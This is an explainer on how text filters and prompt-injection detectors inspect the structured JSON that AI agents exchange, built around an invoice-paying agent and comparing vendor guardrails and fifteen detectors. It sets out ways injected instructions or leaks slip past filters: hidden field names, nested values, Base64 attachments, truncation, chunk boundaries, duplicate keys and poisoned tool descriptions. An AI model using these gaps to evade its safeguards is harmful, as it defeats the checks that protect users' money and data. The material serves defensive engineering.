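# What text filters miss in the structured data of AI agents

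## How agents exchange data, and what text filters do

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as looking up a customer, sending an email or paying a bill. The model and the software exchange a great deal of structured data, which is data arranged in named fields with declared types, such as an amount, an account number or a choice from a fixed list. Many of the safeguards around agents are text filters, which are classifiers, judging models or pattern matchers that read text and then pass, flag or block it. Most developers designed these filters with prose in mind. The filters can catch an instruction hidden in an email, but they have much less evidence of harm when an account number is wrong or when a secret leaves the company as a series of ordinary-looking choices.

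### The agent loop

A language model produces text and nothing else, so it cannot query a database or move money by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, describes the usual arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what shape their inputs take, the model chooses when to use them, and ordinary code does the work. The two sides meet in a loop:

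1. The application sends the model the user's request, with a description of each available tool.
2. The model replies with an answer for the user or with a tool call, which names a tool and gives its arguments in JSON, a plain-text notation for records.
3. The application reads the call and runs the tool.
4. The application turns the tool output into text, adds it to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
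5. The loop goes round again until the model answers without calling a tool.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls the component that chooses each next action the planner. In the simplest agents, the planner does little more than pass the conversation to the model and carry out whatever call the model returns. But a planner doesn't have to carry out every call. The application is responsible for running or refusing each one, so code can intervene at every call.

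The fourth step matters a good deal for filters because it removes the distinction between numbers and text. In a database, an amount is stored as a number, and a sentence can't be put in its place. But Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* tells developers to encode a number or a JSON object as a string before returning it, and OpenAI's *Function calling* says that a result should typically be a string, which the model then interprets. Costa and colleagues describe how the application then joins the whole conversation into a single prompt at each turn. The model therefore receives digits, field names, the user's request and a stranger's remarks in one sequence. Files can be an exception, since Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* also allows image and document blocks in a tool output, and a PDF can reach the model that way.

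This kind of exchange is now routine. In July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Under the protocol's tool specification, a tool may return any JSON value as structured content. It should also send the same value as text, for compatibility with older software.

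### Types, schemas and an invoice

A few data types cover most of what agents send and receive. A string is a run of characters, and an integer is a whole number. A Boolean is either true or false. An enum is a field whose value must come from a fixed list. A nested record is a record stored in a field of another record. JSON has no type for files, so programs usually encode an attachment as one very long string of letters and digits.

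A schema is a machine-checkable description of a record's fields, their types and their allowed values. The most common notation is JSON Schema. The JSON Schema tutorial *Creating your first schema* builds one for a shop's catalogue, in which every product must have an integer identifier, a name and a price above zero. A program called a validator checks whether a record matches a schema. A schema can also use an enum, which limits a field to a fixed list of values. JSON Schema's *Enumerated values* gives the example of a street light whose colour may be red, amber or green, so a record with a blue light fails.

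Developers declare tool arguments in the same notation. OpenAI advises them to choose types that make nonsensical calls impossible. For example, a light switch with separate Booleans for "on" and "off" is a poor design, because a model can set both to true.

Consider a company whose agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. One invoice reaches the agent as this record:

```json
{
  "supplier": "northfield_paper",
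  "amount_cents": 248000,
  "bank_account": "GB82WEST12345698765432",
  "note": "Paper and toner for March. Please quote order 7731.",
  "attachment": {
    "filename": "invoice-0412.pdf",
    "media_type": "application/pdf",
    "data": "JVBERi0xLjcK..."
  }
}
```

The schema for such records could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier": { "enum": ["northfield_paper", "harbour_freight", "ilex_cleaning"] },
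    "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
    "bank_account": { "type": "string" },
    "note": { "type": "string" },
    "attachment": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "filename": { "type": "string" },
        "media_type": { "enum": ["application/pdf"] },
        "data": { "type": "string" }
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["supplier", "amount_cents", "bank_account"]
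}
```

A validator using this schema rejects an unknown supplier or an amount written in words, but it accepts any characters in the note and bank account fields.

The agent has two tools. The payment tool takes a supplier, an amount and a bank account, and transfers the money. The reporting tool posts the state of an invoice to a portal that suppliers can read: a status from a fixed list, the number of days until payment, and a Boolean for whether the money has been sent. The agent can also see the company's purchase records, because it must check each invoice against an order.

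Real invoices mix data types similarly. OpenPeppol's *Peppol International (PINT) model for Billing*, a specification for electronic invoices that follows the European standard, allows for amounts due, bank transfer details, coded reasons for charges, written descriptions of the goods and attached files of a few permitted types. In the November 2025 version, OpenPeppol (2026) removed the sentence that ruled out attaching a PDF copy of the invoice itself. An invoice agent may well receive the same bill both as fields and as a document, and nothing in the file format ensures that the two agree.

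### What a text filter does

A filter can read each tool output before the model does, or each tool call before the application runs it. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model at the second point in its tests on agents. Text filters have three common designs.

A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from examples of attacks and harmless text. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, and the application flags any text that scores above a threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of these classifiers, ranging from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, all far smaller than the models that run agents.

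A judging model is a general-purpose language model prompted with a question. Liu gave two such models the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first word of the reply. The judge has an advantage over most classifiers because it receives the user's request, but its answer depends heavily on the wording of the question.

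A pattern matcher searches for strings in a known format, such as a sixteen-digit card number with a valid check digit, or for entries on a list of known secrets. It does not learn. Companies mostly use pattern matchers on outgoing data, to stop leaks of confidential material.

Liu calls a detector the easiest defence to deploy because it requires no change to the agent or the model. Other defences take more work, since the company must either retrain the model to ignore instructions inside data or redesign the agent so that untrusted data never reaches the planner. A filter is a separate program that the company inserts between the tool and the model. When the filter flags something, the application drops the text or stops and asks a person.

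In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) is deeply suspicious of commercial guardrails that advertise a catch rate of 95%, which he regards as a failing grade in web security. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends fourteen invoices has a better than even chance of getting at least one through, because the chance that the filter stops all fourteen is about 0.49 (0.95 to the fourteenth power). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who can see which ones failed will do better. Microsoft's engineers similarly write in *Information-flow control*, a post for developers, that classifiers help but security cannot rest only on defences that work with some probability. A cheap filter that stops most attacks is still useful, provided nobody relies on it alone to keep the money safe.

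### Two threats, and how they combine

The invoice agent faces two dangers. Data from someone the company has no reason to trust may steer what the agent does (a threat to integrity), and data that should stay inside the company may leak (a threat to confidentiality).

The best-known attack on integrity is indirect prompt injection, in which an agent reads data written by a third party and the data changes what the agent does. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake et al., 2023) introduced the term. A supplier could, for instance, write instructions to the agent in the note field instead of a message to the accounts department. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) explains that the attack is possible because a model processes its instructions and untrusted content in the same context, with no reliable separation between them. *Indirect Prompt Injection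 in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

The threat to confidentiality is exfiltration, which means moving confidential data to someone who isn't allowed to have it. An attacker can cause it through an injection, but it can also happen without an attacker. In Microsoft's example, an agent answers a user's neglected emails. One email contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from a curious colleague who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, and the agent, trying to be helpful, may include them in its reply. Microsoft's proposed remedy uses labels that record how far each piece of data is trusted and who may read it.

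Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a short test for when the two threats combine. An agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the content that gets the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. One of Willison's examples, a tool server for the code-hosting site GitHub, provided all three. It could read public bug reports, which anyone can write, as well as read private code and publish proposed changes.

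The invoice agent also has all three. The purchase records are private, the invoices come from outside, and the reporting tool writes to a portal that suppliers read. Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination altogether, which is hard to do here because the agent has to read invoices and check them against the purchase records. Removing the reporting tool would disrupt the agent's work least, but the payment tool would still send amounts to people outside the company. The test also covers only data theft. An attacker who wants the company's money sent to the wrong account needs the invoice and the payment tool, but no private data.

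### Measuring the defences

Two rates describe a filter on its own. The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags:

true-positive rate = attacks flagged ÷ all attacks

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake:

false-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive and false-positive rates, so neither means much without the other. Liu therefore reports the true-positive rate at the threshold where the false-positive rate is 1%. Even at that rate, false alarms can outnumber detected attacks, because harmless records are far more common. Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices, of which 10 are malicious, and its filter catches 80% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. It will flag 8 malicious invoices and about 100 harmless ones. False alarms also accumulate within a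 task. If an agent reads ten tool outputs during one job, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, nearly one job in ten will stop unnecessarily.

Two further measures describe the whole agent, including its filter. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. Utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes correctly. The two need to be read together, because an agent that refuses to do anything scores zero on both. An attack that gets past the filter can still fail, because the model may ignore the injected instruction or try to follow it without success.

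Most research on these defences uses AgentDojo, a simulated environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built at ETH Zurich (*AgentDojo*, 2024). It has four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking. The first version contained 97 user tasks, one of which was to pay a bill stored in a file. The researchers paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. Banking, with 16 tasks and 9 goals, supplied 144 of the 629 test cases. Later versions are larger, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. The attacker's text goes into places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email.

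AgentDojo scores a run with fixed code that inspects the state of the simulated world afterwards and checks, for example, whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report utility with and without attacks. Under attack, a run counts towards utility only if the agent finishes the user's task without causing any of the attacker's side effects.

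*StepGuard* adds a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in shopping, on GitHub and in daily life. Some of the third-party text in AgentDyn contains instructions that the agent should follow. The note in the invoice above contains a similar instruction, to quote order 7731, so a filter that blocks every outside instruction would block that invoice.

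## What a text filter reads in a structured message

A filter can judge an instruction in the invoice's note field only if the note reaches it in readable form. Several steps lie between the supplier's record and the filter's score, and most of them are ordinary code that a developer or vendor has written:

1. The application runs the filter at some point in the agent loop.
2. It selects the parts of the message to send.
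3. It decodes anything that arrives encoded.
4. It turns the selection into one string.
5. It cuts the string to the filter's length limit.
6. The filter scores what remains.
7. The application acts on the score.

Content can drop out at each of the first five steps, usually without a warning. A harmful invoice whose harmful part has dropped out gets a low score, just as a harmless invoice does.

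### Where the filter sits

A filter made for a chatbot reads the user's request and the final answer. For the invoice agent, the request may be just "pay this week's invoices", and the answer may be a line confirming three payments. The filter doesn't read the invoices, which arrive as tool outputs, or the payments, which the agent makes through tool calls.

Microsoft lists four points at which its guardrails can scan an agent: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output. In June 2026, scanning of tool calls and tool responses was still in preview, and it works only if the developer configures it. It also works only with tools that support it. In April 2026 Microsoft named eight such tools and tool types, including Azure Functions and several search services. A guardrail assigned to an agent replaces the one on its underlying model, so a check set on the model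 stops running unless the agent's guardrail also includes it.

In its standard setup, OpenAI's Guardrails library runs the injection check before and after every tool call, but checks for personal data and jailbreaks only at the agent's own input and output. The personal-data check therefore doesn't cover data that leaves through a tool call.

Tool descriptions reach the model by another route, because the application sends them with each request. Few developers think of them as untrusted, since their company chose the tools. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on an agent much like the one in this example. In that attack, a company adds an outside service that validates suppliers' bank details. Someone later changes the description of the service's tool but not its name, adding an instruction to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to the agent's next call. When an analyst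 asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the summary along with the query, and the service returns a plausible answer. A filter on tool outputs finds nothing, because that answer is harmless.

Microsoft recommends scanning tool descriptions with its Prompt Shields filter and reviewing any change to them as strictly as a change to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. It also recommends checking outgoing call parameters for sensitive data. An application can also store the approved description and refuse to load the tool if the text differs, which doesn't require a classifier. The stored copy should include the tool's schema, because each field in it can have its own description.

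### Which parts it selects

Amazon's Bedrock is a service for running language models. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, a guardrail on a conversation evaluates the text of prompts and replies, but not tool results, tool definitions or the arguments that the model generates for a tool call. If a company built the invoice agent with such a guardrail, it would not evaluate the invoices or payments, even with every filter at its strictest level, unless the developer submitted them separately.

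Developers can wrap chosen content in a guarded block. AWS warns that once a message contains such a block, the guardrail skips everything outside the guarded blocks, although an example in the same guide shows a word filter still checking the rest. A developer who wraps the invoice note might therefore stop the guardrail from checking the user's request.

The parts of a message that a guardrail checks depend on how the developer connects it. agentgateway, a program that sits between applications and models, sends Bedrock's guardrail the system prompt, message text and tool results by default, and call arguments only on request. In *InvokeGuardrailChecks API has been added to Amazon Bedrock!*, Jinno (2026), a consultant, describes a newer interface for agents that evaluates whatever content the application submits and returns confidence scores. So a buyer who hears "we use Bedrock Guardrails"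 learns very little about whether anything checks the invoices.

Even within a record, a filter may read only some of the values. ai-tool-guard's *Guards* describes a detector that joins all the string values in a tool call's arguments into one text and compares it with patterns for known attacks. For a payment, that text would include the supplier and the account number but not the amount, which is an integer, so the detector couldn't notice a payment a hundred times too large. Leaving out numbers is reasonable when the only aim is to find instructions, because an integer can't contain a sentence.

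Field names are a harder case. The developer usually chooses them, but the invoice schema allows extra fields, so a supplier can add one, choose its name and still pass validation. Spreadsheets have a similar weakness, because programs often turn column headings into field names. But field names can also cause a filter to flag harmless text. When Liu removed them from AgentDojo's tool outputs, the detector PIGuard flagged 6.7% of harmless outputs, down from 20.0%, and caught about as many attacks as before. Developers therefore have a good reason to strip names from the text the filter reads, but the filter then misses any instruction placed in a name, and the planner still receives it. A sensible compromise is to strip only the names that the schema defines.

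A simpler mistake is to loop over only the top-level fields, which misses the filename in the invoice because it lies inside the attachment record. The code has to descend into every nested record and list. It also needs a depth limit so that a maliciously nested record can't exhaust the program's resources, and the application should refuse anything below that limit rather than skip it, because an attacker could hide text there.

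### Encodings and attachments

The attachment's data field holds a PDF in Base64, the usual way of encoding a file as text. Google's filter, Model Armor, doesn't decode Base64, hexadecimal, URL encoding or encrypted text, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. If the company sends the whole invoice record as text, the filter therefore scores the attachment as a meaningless string of characters. Model Armor can read PDFs and Microsoft Office documents submitted as files, so it reads the words on the page if the company's code first extracts the PDF and submits it that way.

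Some gateways do this extraction. LiteLLM, which relays requests to many model providers, has decoded attachments and passed the bytes to Model Armor since version 1.92.0. It recognises the file and document blocks in OpenAI's and Anthropic's message formats. The invoice's data field is neither, so the company would probably have to write its own code for it.

Decoding the PDF may not be enough. Model Armor doesn't screen images inside files, and many invoices are scans, in which each page is a single image. A text extractor finds no words in such a file, but a model that accepts PDFs as documents may be able to read them.

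### When the filter and the recipient disagree

As with the scanned invoice, the filter, the model and the receiving tool may each interpret the same bytes differently. Language models can often decode Base64 without a tool, and one of Microsoft's defences relies on this. Its spotlighting option converts untrusted documents to Base64 before the model receives them, so that the model treats their content as less trustworthy than the user's request. A filter that can't decode Base64 must run before that conversion. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), a researcher used a similar mismatch in August 2026 to extract user data from xAI's assistant Grok, which decrypted instructions that its guardrails had apparently processed only as scrambled text.

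A person who approves payments also reads the document, but may not see all of its text. Microsoft (2025) points out that an attacker can hide text from the user by setting it in white on a white background or by using non-printing characters. A text extractor picks up white text that the approver can't see. Character recognition, which works from an image of the page, would also miss the white text, though it would find the words in a scan. A filter that has to handle both scanned PDFs and PDFs with hidden text needs both methods.

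The tool that receives a message can interpret it differently from the filter. The payment tool may remove spaces from an account number before using it, so a pattern matcher that compares raw strings with a list of blocked accounts can miss a blocked account written with spaces. JSON parsers also differ in how they handle a record in which the same field appears twice. Some keep the first value, some keep the last, and others reject the record. If the filter's parser keeps one account number and the payment tool's parser keeps the other, the tool pays an account that the filter never checked. Parsing the record once, rejecting duplicate fields and giving the parsed result to both programs prevents this mismatch.

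The most direct remedy for the wider problem is to decode the data before inspecting it. The application tries each encoding it knows, and the filter scores each result. This requires a decoder for every format, a limit on layers because one encoded string can contain another, and a limit on decoded size because a small compressed file can expand enormously. Guessing the encoding also produces noise. For example, the word "Invoices" is valid Base64 and decodes to six meaningless bytes. The record's media type helps by identifying the content as a PDF, but it may be wrong because the supplier wrote it too.

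The application can instead inspect the form that the recipient will use. For the model, that is the exact string or page image that the application will add to the conversation. For the payment tool, it is the account number with the spaces removed. This avoids many mismatches but requires a separate inspection for each recipient. It works less well for models than for tools, because a model has no fixed decoder and may decode a string at one step that it did not decode earlier. Restricting the recipient to the inspected form is more dependable. If the application extracts a PDF's text, filters it and gives the model only that text, the model has no other version to read. But the agent then loses the layout, stamps and signatures, some of which may help it notice a forged invoice.

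Security companies also sell "content disarm and reconstruction" programs, which rebuild files from safe parts. For a PDF, the program copies plain text and simple images into a new file. This removes scripts and most of the odd structures that programs interpret differently. It also invalidates digital signatures and may strip out the machine-readable copy that some European invoices carry inside the PDF. The new file keeps ordinary sentences, including any instructions to the agent, so a filter still has to check it.

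The last option is to refuse whatever the filter can't decode. LiteLLM blocks attachments that a request identifies only by a file reference or a web address, because the bytes never pass through the gateway and Model Armor can't scan them. An administrator can switch this off, and some will want to, since file references are the usual pattern on Google's Vertex AI. LiteLLM also refuses documents above Model Armor's limit of 4 megabytes, but it lets images in the request through without a scan. For the invoice agent, refusal is a good default. A supplier whose encrypted PDF is rejected can send another one, and a payment that arrives two days late does less damage than one to the wrong account. The delays might be harder to accept in a hospital or a customer-service inbox.

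### Conversion to text and the length limit

After the application selects and decodes the content, it has to write everything as one string, and the format of that string affects what the filter detects. Liu ran into this problem when labelling AgentDojo's tool outputs. AgentDojo converts its records to YAML, a notation similar to JSON, and the conversion breaks long sentences over several lines. Searching for the exact text of an attack did not reliably find it, so Liu instead compared each output with the output of the same call in an environment without attacks. A pattern matcher with a list of known phrases will have the same trouble unless it first replaces line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces.

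A filter's accuracy may also depend on how the source of the text is labeled. Sheltron, one of the detectors in Liu's comparison, accepts a tag for the source of its input. On records from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service agents, it wrongly flagged 85.6% of harmless outputs when they were tagged "other" and 4.4% when they were tagged as tool results.

The detectors that Liu tested also limit the length of their input, to between 512 and 2,048 tokens, the units into which models divide text. Google estimates that a token is about four characters, so 512 tokens are about 2,000 characters. Liu ran most of these detectors as their documentation describes, which meant discarding any text past the limit.

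Attachments make this limit a serious problem for invoices. A PDF of 100,000 bytes becomes about 133,000 characters in Base64, or about 33,000 tokens at Google's ratio. The note comes before the attachment in the example record, but JSON doesn't fix the order of fields. If the attachment comes first, the note is far beyond the limit of every detector in the comparison. The company can avoid this by removing the attachment from the record and handling it separately.

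Splitting a long text is better than discarding its end, but an instruction that straddles a boundary can reach the filter as two fragments. This can happen with TrueFoundry, another gateway, which divides long prompts into pieces that don't overlap, sends each piece to Microsoft's Prompt Shields and blocks the request if any piece is flagged. Sheltron uses overlapping windows. If windows of 1,024 tokens start 768 tokens apart, neighbouring windows share 256 tokens, and any passage of up to 256 tokens fits entirely within at least one window. The filter then has to score about a third more text.

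Filters also differ in what they return for a text that is too long. Google Cloud's Model Armor has a limit of 10,000 tokens for detecting injections and 130,000 for detecting sensitive data. When a text is over the limit and the filter has found nothing, it returns "execution skipped" instead of "match found" or "no match found". An application that blocks only on "match found" will treat a skipped invoice as clean. Prompt Shields accepts up to 10,000 characters of documents per call and returns an error for anything longer, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*. An error is harder to overlook than a skipped check, but an application can still be written to continue after one.

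### Scoring the record or its fields

The application can send the filter the whole record as one text or send each field separately. Sending the whole record preserves context. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, and a tool returns the temperature together with the user's bank balance. OpenAI's check, which uses a judging model, flags the balance as unrelated private data. It can do so because it has the field name, which identifies the number as a bank balance, and the user's request, which was only about the weather.

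Separate scoring removes the braces, names and codes that trigger false alarms in some detectors, and it identifies the field that caused the alarm. But false alarms accumulate across fields, just as they do across the tool outputs in a job. The invoice contains eight field names and seven values, so with an independent 1% risk for each of the fifteen pieces, the chance of at least one false alarm is

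1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14

so about one harmless invoice in seven would be stopped. Keeping the rate for the whole invoice at 1% would require a rate of about 0.07% per piece, and a threshold that strict will let more attacks through.

Separate scoring also fails when an instruction is split across fields. Part of it could be in the note and the rest in the filename, with neither part suspicious by itself. The planner receives both in one sequence and can connect them. The same can happen across several tool outputs, because Model Armor inspects each prompt and response independently and keeps no history of the conversation.

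A mixed approach would probably work best for the invoice. The application can join all the text a supplier is free to write (the note, the filename, the unrestricted bank account field and any unexpected field names) and score it as one passage. Ordinary code can check the supplier, the amount and the media type against the schema, because those fields have narrow types. The filter then has less irrelevant text to process, and most of the places where text could be hidden are in the same passage.

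### DataFilter

A detector flags its input as a whole, so an application that drops a flagged invoice also loses the amount and the account number. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing only the injected text. The filter is a language model that takes the user's instruction and the untrusted data, and returns the data without the injection.

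They made it by training Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a public collection of instructions with accompanying data. From about 19,000 harmless examples, they made further versions with a simulated injection at the start, at the end or somewhere in the middle. Training minimised

L(θ) = −log p_θ(x_clean | u, x)

where u is the user's instruction, x is the data that may contain an injection, and x_clean is the correct output. The loss is small when the model, with parameters θ, gives a high probability to an exact copy of the harmless text. In early experiments the filter sometimes deleted an injection and then made up a continuation of the remaining text. Wang and colleagues added examples in which the harmless data breaks off abruptly, so that the model learned to stop there.

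A model that rewrites a whole JSON string sometimes returns invalid JSON, so Wang and colleagues handle structured data separately. They parse the record with ordinary code, run the filter on each field name and value, including those in nested records, and put the cleaned pieces back into the original structure. They suggest the same approach for HTML, XML and YAML.

The rebuilt invoice is always valid JSON, and an injection in the note can't damage the brackets around the next field. The method also covers field names and nested values, which other filters may skip. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model, DataFilter reduced the success rates of the two strongest of four standard attacks from 42.2% and 42.5% to 0.2% and 0.0%. Utility without an attack fell from 81.4% to 79.4% with DataFilter, and to 36.6% with DataSentinel, a detector that flags many harmless outputs.

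A filtered invoice can be valid JSON and still not match its schema if the filter has changed a field name or emptied a required value, so the application should validate the record again after rebuilding it. The model can also miscopy text, and one wrong digit in a bank account number is enough to misdirect a payment. Since DataFilter should only delete text, the application could check that the output contains only characters from the input, in their original order, but this check would miss a deleted digit. It would be safer to have code handle amounts and account numbers without passing them through the filter.

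DataFilter also shares the weakness of separate scoring because it processes each piece without the neighbouring fields. It must also distinguish legitimate requests, such as the one to quote order 7731, from injected ones. An early version, which didn't receive the user's instruction, blocked every attack on AgentDojo by deleting anything that looked like a command, including many harmless requests. Giving the filter the user's task reduced that problem. DataFilter still can't correct a false account number, because the number doesn't look like a command.

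Wang and colleagues estimate that DataFilter adds less than $0.0005 and 0.6 seconds to each AgentDojo task. Developers must extract a short version of the user's request because the filter works poorly with very long ones. Determined attackers are a much bigger problem. When another language model was given information about the defence and repeatedly rewrote the injections, 83% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 100% without a defence. Some of the successful injections were disguised as a necessary step in the user's task. DataFilter did better than the alternatives in that test, but a company that expects persistent attackers can't rely on it to protect payments.

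### What the application does with the result

Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* lists the usual choices for an application, which can allow the content, block it, redact part of it, try again or, for a tool call, wait for approval. By default, OpenAI's library rejects the offending tool call or output and lets the agent continue so it can explain the problem to the user. Microsoft's library stops the agent until the user sends another message. Stopping is safer for payments, but when an agent works through invoices overnight, one false alarm can hold up the rest of the batch.

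Redaction causes problems in typed data. A placeholder in the bank account field is still a string, so it passes schema validation and the mistake surfaces only when the bank rejects the payment. An integer field can't hold a placeholder at all. Bedrock reports the same stop reason whether it has masked a value or blocked the whole message, so developers must turn on tracing to tell the two apart. AWS warns that the trace contains the original values. A company that stores these traces in its ordinary logs creates a second copy of the data it was trying to hide.

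Some filters report violations but don't block them. Model Armor has a mode that only records violations, and even in its blocking mode, it returns a verdict that the calling service has to act on.

### What four commercial filters cover

The table compares the vendors' own documentation. "Not stated" means that the vendor's description doesn't make clear whether the filter reads that part.

| Filter and date of documentation | Tool outputs | Tool call arguments | Tool descriptions and schemas | Files and images |
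|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Guardrails, injection check (November 2025) | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails in Converse (November 2026) | No | No | No | Images in guarded blocks; documents, audio and video not stated |
| Google Cloud Model Armor (October 2026) | Not stated; covers "prompts and responses" | Not stated | Not stated | PDF, CSV, TXT, Word, PowerPoint, Excel; JPEG, PNG and BMP. No images inside files, no audio or video |
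| Microsoft Prompt Shields (June 2026) | Yes, in preview, for agents with supported tools | No; other guardrail controls can | Recommended in security advice, but not a listed scanning point | Documents, emails and web pages; file formats not stated |

OpenAI has since moved its Guardrails documentation to new sites, so its row is the most likely to be out of date. Only Google is explicit about encodings. Microsoft lists "encoding attacks" among the attacks Prompt Shields recognises but does not say whether the filter decodes the text or only detects that it is encoded.

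A filter may check even less when a company uses it through another product. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the integration does not screen prompts or responses that contain documents, even though Model Armor can read PDFs that an application submits directly. In Microsoft's older Foundry portal, the filter reads the latest user message by default. It checks a retrieved document for indirect attacks only if the developer marks where the document begins and ends. Microsoft also advises escaping the document's special characters so that the safety system can parse it.

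A company can check what its filter reads without relying on the documentation. It can configure the filter to block a made-up word, then send test invoices that each contain the word in a different place, such as the note, a field name, a nested value, the end of a long record or a PDF. If an invoice gets through, the filter probably doesn't read the part that contains the word.

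## How well injection detectors work on tool outputs

Even if the supplier's note reaches the filter decoded and complete, the filter still has to recognise an injection among names, codes and numbers, and let thousands of harmless records through. Developers usually choose a detector by its scores on public collections of prompts and documents. Liu found that, for several popular detectors, those scores do not predict how well the detector performs inside an agent.

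### Replaying correct tool calls

A fair test needs tool outputs that are certain to be harmless. For every user task, AgentDojo includes a sequence of tool calls that solves it. Liu ran these calls with ordinary code, without a language model or an attack, and recorded the outputs. This gave 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks, and the same method gave 1,533 from 675 tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark.

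Liu put injected text wherever AgentDojo lets an outsider write, ran the same calls again, and counted any output that differed from the clean run as injected. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu took instructions from the InjecAgent collection and added them to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write. A third test used BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with inserted instructions.

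The table gives the results for all fifteen detectors. The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold, while the detection columns use a threshold that produces 1% false positives on that benchmark. Liu set this threshold on the same harmless examples used in the test, which favours the detectors slightly, because a company has to choose its threshold in advance.

| Detector (year) | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
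|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel (2025) | 0.9% | 0.0% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M (2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
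| TestSavant-L (2024) | 3.2% | 1.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS (2023) | 78.5% | 93.1% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 (2025) | 2.1% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 (2024) | 31.9% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small (2024) | 12.1% | 1.4% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
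| ProtectAI v1 (2023) | 3.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Prismor does well on AgentDojo and badly on τ-bench, while Sheltron does the opposite. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two orders are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The coefficient for detection was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. Fifteen detectors are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between the AgentDojo and τ-bench rankings, so the large reversals by individual detectors are stronger evidence than the coefficient that rankings change between benchmarks.

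False alarms were more consistent, with a coefficient of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, although tests on prose did not predict them. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench. A harmless output can trigger an alarm without containing anything like an instruction. In one AgentDojo task, a tool returns a single field confirming a new password, and PIGuard gives it a score of 1.00.

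The two judging models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, did reasonably well at the 1% setting. Qwen caught 57.4% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 54.3% of those on τ-bench, while Llama caught 55.3% and 78.3%. Llama's training data ends before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have memorised the answers. But its AgentDojo figure is very uncertain (95% interval 26.6% to 75.2%) because a few high-scoring harmless outputs set the threshold. Horizon-Labs beat both judges on both agent benchmarks, though each judge is more than twenty times its size.

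### False alarms over a whole task

False alarms add up when the invoice agent pays a batch of invoices in one task. If the agent reads 20 tool outputs per task, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors stops about 18% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). This is close to the worst case of 20%, which would occur if no task had more than one false alarm. If a false alarm on one output always meant false alarms on all 20, the figure would be 1%.

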